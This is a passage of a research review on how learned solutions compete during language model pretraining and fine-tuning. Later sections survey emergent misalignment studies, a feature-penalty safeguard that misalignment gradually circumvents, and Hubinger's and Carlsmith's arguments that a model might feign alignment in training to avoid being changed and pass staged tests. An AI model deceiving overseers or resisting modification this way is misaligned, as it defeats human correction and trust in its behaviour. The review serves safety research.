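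It is also unclear whether induction heads ever controlled the answers on the worked-example tasks. Accuracy on these tasks began to rise when induction heads appeared, but testing this would require disabling the heads at early checkpoints. Yin and Steinhardt consider another possibility, that the changing heads do several jobs at once and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. They think this is less likely because models also rely on function-vector heads with low induction scores. However, the importance of those heads is only weak evidence about whether the changing heads do several jobs.

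The heads appeared at about the same steps in every size of Pythia. With only eight checkpoints per model, a modest effect of model size on timing would be easy to miss.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a clearer case of addition in OLMo-2. In its prompts, some labels occur twice and others once. Three abilities appeared in order:

1. Copying a repeated label was present at the first checkpoint of both models tested, after 21 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model and 42 billion in the 7-billion one. It remained to the end.
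2. Withholding an answer when labels had occurred only once came next. The smaller model still gave a label on 60% to 73% of these prompts up to 315 billion tokens, but on at most 17% from 839 billion onwards. The larger model was already at 17% at its first checkpoint.
3. Retrieving the right label for a category came last. The larger model could do it by 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy. The smaller one never could.

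### A state that reverses its effect

Copying can also interfere with a later solution. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where two names appear, one is repeated, and the other is the right continuation. After 4 billion tokens, OLMo-1B chose the right name 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but at the end of training it was always right.

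The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name with the state from a matching sentence without the repetition. This raised the right name's score relative to the other name's by 0.045 at the early checkpoint, but lowered it by 5.1 at the end of training. The original state had therefore pushed the model slightly towards the wrong name early on and strongly towards the right one by the end.

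An intervention like this is better evidence of an internal change than a correlation is. But the early effect was less than a hundredth of the late one, so this model had hardly any early solution to replace at that checkpoint. Two checkpoints are also too few to tell whether the model refined an existing mechanism or built a new one in the same place.

### A form of in-context learning that appears and fades

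*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori et al., 2024) is the closest parallel to the Omniglot experiments. It studies structural in-context learning (ICL), in which a model works out how to treat a word from its surroundings even if the word is new. People do this when they read "the gluck is wug" and infer that "gluck" is a noun. The paper tests for structural ICL by replacing a word's embedding with random numbers.

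They first looked at checkpoints of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They used a simple classifier on the model's middle layers to tell whether a word was a noun or an adjective. For random words, the classifier's accuracy rose early and then fell to chance. They also swapped nouns and adjectives, as in "The happy is dog". As training went on, the classifier's answers increasingly followed the word's usual part of speech instead of its position.

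The benefit of context faded sooner for common words than for rare ones. A race between using context and memorizing predicts this, because the model gets more training on common words and so memorizes them sooner.

Pythia-1.4B showed a similar rise and fall. The model had to complete an argument of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and it was counted as correct if it gave Z a higher probability than Y. Accuracy became nearly perfect with ordinary letters, but when X had a random embedding, accuracy rose early in pretraining and later fell below chance.

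That is good behavioral evidence that an early ability fades while the model improves at the same task with familiar words. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism behind the ability disappeared. In the researchers' small synthetic models, trained embeddings clustered by part of speech, far from random embeddings. A random embedding may therefore have become so unlike the model's usual inputs that an intact mechanism could no longer process it.

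A model that ignored the context should score about 50%, so Pythia's below-chance score doesn't look like a simple loss of ICL. A model that merely copied what had followed "All X are" would answer Y and score close to zero, so the decline could reflect more copying from the context.

A result on GPT-2 large also suggests that much of the mechanism can remain. The finished model got only 2% of these arguments right with a random X. Anand and colleagues then trained it for another 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, with about 10% of tokens replaced by random embeddings. Accuracy with a random X rose to 93%, while accuracy on ordinary letters barely changed. Since the extra training was not on such arguments, the model probably still had most of what it needed to complete them.

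### Features that fade and features that stay

Some researchers track a model's internal features instead of its behavior. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. A crosscoder does this for several checkpoints at once, so researchers can compare features across them.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Pythia-1B went from near chance to over 90% accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed at about that level until the end, at 286 billion. Its internal features kept changing during the plateau. For each feature, the researchers estimated how its effect on the task was divided among three checkpoints:

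| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the word piece "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Detects plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Detects prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Detectors for particular word pieces generally faded, while detectors for grammatical categories grew stronger. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over 3 trillion tokens. This is some evidence that later features replace earlier ones, and the shift happened without any visible change in accuracy. But nobody has shown that the early detectors together form a complete solution that competes with the later one. The effects were also estimated from gradients, and the researchers labeled the features by hand.

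Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, emphasize the features that persist. They trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models and matched features that responded to the same tokens. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold within the first 1% of training. About 50 features in each model were especially long-lasting, and most of these existed by step 1,000.

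The researchers selected these features for their persistence, so the interesting result is how much the models depended on them. Removing them raised the loss by 0.90 in the 160-million-parameter model and by 0.52 in the 410-million-parameter model. Removing a similar number of comparable but less persistent features raised it by 0.57 and 0.14, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap only for the smaller model.

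Stecher and colleagues then kept the features but reset their output directions to those from step 1,000. This did about as much damage as removing the features. One possible explanation is that a feature responds to the same tokens throughout training while its effect on the rest of the model changes, which would be refinement. Another is that the model's whole internal coordinate system drifted, so an old direction would no longer fit even if the feature's role had stayed the same.

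### Memorizing first and generalizing later

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that generalization can emerge well after memorization during the pretraining of a large language model. The study used a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. As the model generalized, the routes that examples took through it became more similar and more consistent.

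The order matches grokking on modular arithmetic, but a late improvement on new data doesn't by itself show that memorization decreased. Routes through a mixture-of-experts model also measure memorization much less directly than the excluded loss does in modular addition.

### How the studies compare

| Change during pretraining | Solutions told apart? | Early one declines? | Internal change explains it? | Timing fits a race? | Most likely process |
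|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short to longer context (Michaelov and colleagues; Chang and Bergen) | Yes | In the output | No, the early part persists | Mixed | Addition |
| Frequency to true values (Chan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not examined | Mostly | Unclear |
| Induction to function-vector heads (Yin and Steinhardt) | Yes | In some heads | Partly | Not shown | Mostly addition |
| Label copying to retrieval (*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*) | Yes | No | No decline to explain | Not shown | Addition |
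| Repeated names (*Copying Before Suppression*) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not shown | Replacement or refinement |
| Structural ICL (Anand and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Disputable | Partly | Unclear |
| Word pieces to grammar (Bayazit and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not shown | Replacement of some features |
| Long-lasting features (Stecher and colleagues) | No | No | No decline to explain | Not shown | Refinement |
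| Delayed generalization (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*) | Partly | Not shown | Partly | Not shown | Unclear |

### Why pretraining is hard to read

The question is hard to answer partly because language models see most of their data only about once. In the small tasks, a network sees the same items thousands of times and benefits each time from having memorized them. In a single pass through web text, memorizing a passage lowers later loss only if the passage or something similar appears again. The model also never fits its whole training set, so researchers lack the usual marker for the end of memorization.

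The learning rate usually shrinks during pretraining. If it falls linearly to zero, the last 10% of steps contribute only 1% of the summed learning rate. A slower solution can then seem to stop gaining on a faster one only because all learning has nearly stopped. The changing rate also makes it hard to compare a crossover time measured in steps with the predictions of a theoretical model that assumes a constant learning rate.

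The training data can also change partway through. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from three stages of OLMo-3's training, of about 1.4 million, 48,000 and 12,000 steps. If an ability declines just after a new stage begins, the new data may be the cause. Chan and colleagues reduced this problem by using mainly checkpoints from OLMo-2's first stage.

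Early solutions can also appear and disappear before the first published checkpoint. For OLMo-2 32B, that checkpoint is at 9 billion tokens, by which time induction heads have usually formed. To see what happens earlier, Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the 1-billion-parameter model. On most of their tasks, frequency dominated within 200 steps.

Finally, many solutions coexist. In the largest models that Michaelov and colleagues studied, their three predictors left up to half of the variation in predictions late in training unexplained.

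Retraining with edited data could provide better evidence on timing. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method for changing selected pretraining documents, continuing training from an early checkpoint, and comparing the result with the original run. Its experiments concern factual knowledge and gender bias, but researchers could use the same method to edit the data so that it supports an early solution less, then test whether the crossover moves as predicted. Disabling the early solution's parts at each checkpoint would then show whether they still determined the model's output.

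The runs would have to be much longer to cover most of the changes in the table. *Rewriting History* retrained OLMo-2 1B for 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared in Pythia only after about 32 billion tokens, and OLMo-2 32B began to compare countries by their actual size only after about 400 billion.

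## What if training stops before the slower solution takes over?

A finished model is the last checkpoint of its training run. Developers usually stop training because the budget has run out or the loss has levelled off, and neither is a sign that the asymptotically preferred solution has taken over.

The loss can flatten well before the slower solution takes over. In the example of two contributions with different decay rates, the error has long since levelled off by time 20, but the slower contribution still supplies only about a sixth of the output. If training stops then, the model relies mainly on its fast solution, so its behavior depends on when training stopped as well as on what the objective favors.

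Whether an early stop helps or hurts depends on which solution the user wants:

| Task | Stopping early gives | Training longer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Generating faces | New faces | Copies of training photographs |
| Labeling Omniglot characters | Answers that follow the examples in the input | Answers from stored labels |
| Modular addition | Memorized sums | A general rule |
| Shortcut that is right 90% of the time | Answers that follow the shortcut | Answers that follow the core feature |
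| Shortcut that is always right | Answers that follow the shortcut | Often the same |

Neither "train longer" nor "stop early" is therefore a safe general rule, and the best stopping time can differ between inputs even within a single run. BERT lost the benefit of context at different times for common and rare words, so any one stopping time is too late for some inputs and too early for others.

### Later training resumes the race

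If training stops, the competition between the solutions resumes with any further pretraining or fine-tuning. The new stage starts from the existing weights but usually uses new data, which can change how fast each solution grows and which one the objective favors. For example, Varma and colleagues' networks lost a general rule when training continued on a small subset of the sums.

Several studies have followed emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning, over time. A model trained on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. When the training data is bad medical advice, two solutions appear to fit it equally well. The narrow solution gives bad advice only on medical questions, while the general one gives harmful answers to all questions.

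### Why the general solution wins

In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Getting the narrow solution was difficult. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Penalizing any change in the model's output probabilities for non-medical questions did work. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

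They then compared the two solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled the fine-tuned weights up and down. The general solution reached a lower training loss, typically with smaller weights.
- **Stability.** They added random noise to the fine-tuned weights. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- **Continued training.** They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and trained further. The model went back to the general solution.

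One hypothesis from the discussion of the post is that a model that is harmful everywhere does better on purely medical data because the narrow model has to identify which questions are medical, and its rare mistakes add a lot to its cross-entropy loss. As an invented example, suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 99% on 98% of the questions, but mistakes the other 2% for non-medical and gives the bad answer only 1%. Its average loss is about 0.10, while a general model that gives every bad answer 92% has a loss of about 0.08. Nobody in the discussion had tested the hypothesis directly.

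The loss comparison is slightly biased against the narrow solution, because that solution was trained with an extra penalty that probably raised its loss on the medical data. The third test partly addresses this objection. After the penalty was removed, training could have improved the narrow solution, but the model moved to the general one instead.

That third test is also the only one that tracks behavior during training, apart from plots of the path the weights took. Turner, Soligo and colleagues did not measure how long each solution takes to learn, and they report no crossover time. Their results are good evidence about which solution the objective favors, but they don't show whether the general solution is also learned faster. If it is, there is no early narrow phase for a developer to preserve.

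### Does broad misalignment arrive late?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for such a phase. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saved roughly eight checkpoints per run, and compared each with a checkpoint trained on secure code. A language model scored the models' answers to 240 prompts for alignment. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both random seeds.

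Seven runs ended in broad misalignment. In each, the researchers found the last checkpoint whose alignment score did not differ significantly from the secure-code version's. On average, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by then. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% by step 8, and its alignment got sharply worse afterwards. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last such checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance. The other two kept 75% and 87%.

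Stopping early mostly worked for the other dataset but failed for bad medical advice. All 12 models trained on that advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no checkpoint combined normal alignment scores with at least 90% of the task performance.

The timing of the code result could come from a fast narrow solution followed by a slow general one. It could also come from one general tendency that grows steadily, if it affects answers similar to the training data first and more distant ones later. The medical result fits this second explanation quite well, since bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to test questions about harm and safety. Schreiber and Goldstein measured only behavior, which isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

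Another study casts some doubt on the idea that stopping early can limit misalignment without leaving the training loss higher. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment mostly rose as loss on the narrow training data fell. They also trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. The largest such gap shrank as they sampled more answers, as would be expected if it were noise.

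The two findings are compatible, because loss can keep falling long after a model has mastered a task. A developer who cares only whether the code is insecure can stop early and give up little, but one who wants the lowest possible loss can't. In this test, Zhang and colleagues varied only the schedule and used one model and one dataset, so a different optimizer might still find a better-aligned solution at the same loss.

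Lowering the learning rate may have the same effect as stopping training early. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not choose among checkpoints of GPT-4o. Instead, they cut the learning rate to about 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. However, smaller steps also change the weights less overall, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from any change in which solution the model learns.

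### A safeguard that wears off

The clearest evidence that training length matters comes from an attempt to block misalignment during fine-tuning. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared a normally aligned model with a misaligned copy and found 20 internal features that could turn misaligned behavior on or off. They then fine-tuned the original model on incorrect financial advice, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the misaligned direction.

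After one pass through the data without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The model still learned to give incorrect financial advice.

With more passes, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the route it took:

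1. They froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. Misalignment still returned, so it did not depend on changes in those layers.
2. They replaced the internal state at the penalized layer with the original model's state while the model wrote its answers. Misalignment disappeared, so the signal was already present at that layer.
3. They repeated the search for features and found new ones at the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalizing these as well kept misalignment consistently lower.

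The most likely explanation is that the penalty blocked the fastest way for the model to become broadly misaligned, and the model slowly learned others. A developer who tested the method after one pass through the training data would have concluded that it worked.

### The order in which a model learns its goals

Some researchers have made a similar argument about goals, with far less evidence. Emergent misalignment shows that training can change a model's behavior broadly, but not that the model has a lasting goal it pursues across situations.

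In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) asks whether training would produce a model that has the intended goal or one that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal later. The two models would give the same answers in training. Hubinger considers the question under high path dependence, where the result depends on the route that training takes, and under low path dependence, where similar training runs all end at essentially the same solution.

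If the route matters, the argument depends on what the model learns first. Early in training it picks up proxies, which are goals that roughly match the intended one. For example, an agent in a video game may learn to go right because the coin is always at the right edge of the screen. Training then improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world, which eventually includes how training works. Two orders are possible:

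- The proxies become perfect first. Deception would then bring no improvement in training performance, so the model keeps the intended goal.
- Knowledge of training comes first. The model then knows more about what its developers want than its own goals reflect, and gradient descent can improve performance by closing this gap.

Training can also close the gap in two ways. It can tie the model's goal to its knowledge of what the developers want, or it can turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model with long-term goals and enough knowledge of training would do what the developers want for now, to avoid being changed. Hubinger expects knowledge to come first, since perfecting a proxy brings diminishing returns, and expects turning proxies into long-term goals to be the easier change. After that change, the content of the goal no longer affects training performance, so further training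 would do little to correct it.

If the path training takes doesn't matter, the outcome depends on the properties of the final solutions. Hubinger argues that a deceptive model can have a very simple goal but needs extra computation to work out how to behave, and he expects the simplicity to matter more than the extra computation. In that case too, training longer wouldn't help.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) takes the danger seriously but questions several steps in the argument. For example, Carlsmith objects that "path dependence" combines separate questions, such as whether random starting weights matter and whether it matters that training must build a solution in small steps. Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the networks end up with a precise algorithm whatever happened earlier in training. Carlsmith replies that this algorithm could still depend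 on the order in which training built it. Varma and colleagues' results support this caution, since the critical dataset size depended on a network's training history.

Another objection is that changing "get coins in this game" to "get coins forever" may improve performance once the change is complete, but gradient descent will make the change only if each small step also improves performance. It isn't obvious that caring about a slightly longer period would do so. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection to the idea that training would create long-term goals because they eventually improve performance, though gradual improvement might be possible in a network with very many weights. The objection is weaker if a long-term goal arises earlier for some other reason.

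Carlsmith also doubts that an early goal would stay fixed, because training keeps adjusting the whole network and goals may not be separate from the skills being adjusted. Weight decay is another reason for doubt, since the loss would not reinforce the exact content of a deceptive model's goal. Hubinger allows for an exception of this kind. The goal could then drift, though perhaps to another goal that also favors deception.

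Further training could therefore make a model safer or more dangerous. In one scenario that Carlsmith describes, a model first acquires long-term goals that favor seeking power, and continued training weakens them because the extra reasoning they require uses up computation. In another, a model starts out aiming only for a high score in training, and continued training makes it deceptive because simpler goals are available. Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes does matter, and that a deceptive model would most likely arise from a goal that appears early and then stays fixed.

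Their estimates differ widely. Hubinger considers deception the default outcome. Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% for a model that pursues goals, understands its own situation and has gone through standard training. Wheaton puts it below 1% by default, assuming unsupervised pretraining and then training to follow directions within ethical limits. Pretraining on human text could matter a lot because it may supply a good concept of the intended goal early, but it may also supply knowledge of how training works. These estimates are judgments about which goals a model learns faster and which ones training ultimately prefers. Nobody has measured either for goals, though researchers could measure both speed and final preference in the small networks.

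### What developers can test

The most direct check is to test the network on inputs for which the possible solutions give different answers, like the swapped labels in Omniglot. The risk of missing a solution nobody has thought of is greater in a language model, where far more tests are possible.

A model can also have learned a solution that doesn't show in its answers. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but misalignment appeared once the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B still behaved like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved more like its secure-code version. It is therefore useful to test models with scaled weights and adversarial prompts as well as ordinary questions.

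A deceptive model would be harder still to catch, because it would try to give the right answers on tests. Hubinger expects that staged opportunities to misbehave would expose some early cases but stop working as models get better at recognizing that they are staged. Retraining on the cases that developers catch might only make the model more cautious. This favors examining the internals of early checkpoints, before the model has a deceptive goal to hide. But it is hard to know how early to look. Carlsmith notes that developers may not be able to tell when a model starts to understand its situation, and that pretraining may already bring it close to that point.

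Running the same tests across checkpoints can reveal a trend that testing only the final model would miss. *Emergent Misalignment* tested a 7-billion-parameter model at every checkpoint of its fine-tuning and found that made-up facts increased early in the medical runs, before other misaligned behavior. This early increase might be a warning sign if it also occurs with other models and data.

Checkpoint tests can miss rare behavior. If none of 720 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or about 4,000 in a million. Testing several checkpoints and choosing one that passes also makes it more likely that a misaligned checkpoint is selected. Suppose a run has eight checkpoints, all of them misaligned, and a test detects the problem in each with a probability of 80%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%.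 "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for a checkpoint that someone picked because it passed. A developer can reduce this selection effect by choosing the checkpoint with one set of tests and confirming the choice with another.

Checkpoints can also help estimate the crossover time if the slower solution can be measured while it is still weak. Suppose it supplies 0.5% of the output at step 100,000 and 1% at step 200,000. If it keeps doubling every 100,000 steps, it will reach 50% at about step 760,000. But if the true value at the first checkpoint was 0.6%, the estimate moves to about step 970,000. A falling learning rate would delay the crossover further. Ordinary accuracy is a poor basis for this estimate because it can stay near chance for most of the time before the crossover. Given this uncertainty, the estimate is more useful for scheduling the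 next test than for deciding how long a model is safe.

Any further training, including customers' fine-tuning on their own data, calls for new tests. Earlier tests may not cover solutions that the new data favor, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty shows that a safeguard can fail just from extra passes through the same data. Developers who keep earlier checkpoints can return to one if a desirable solution disappears, but only if they notice the loss.
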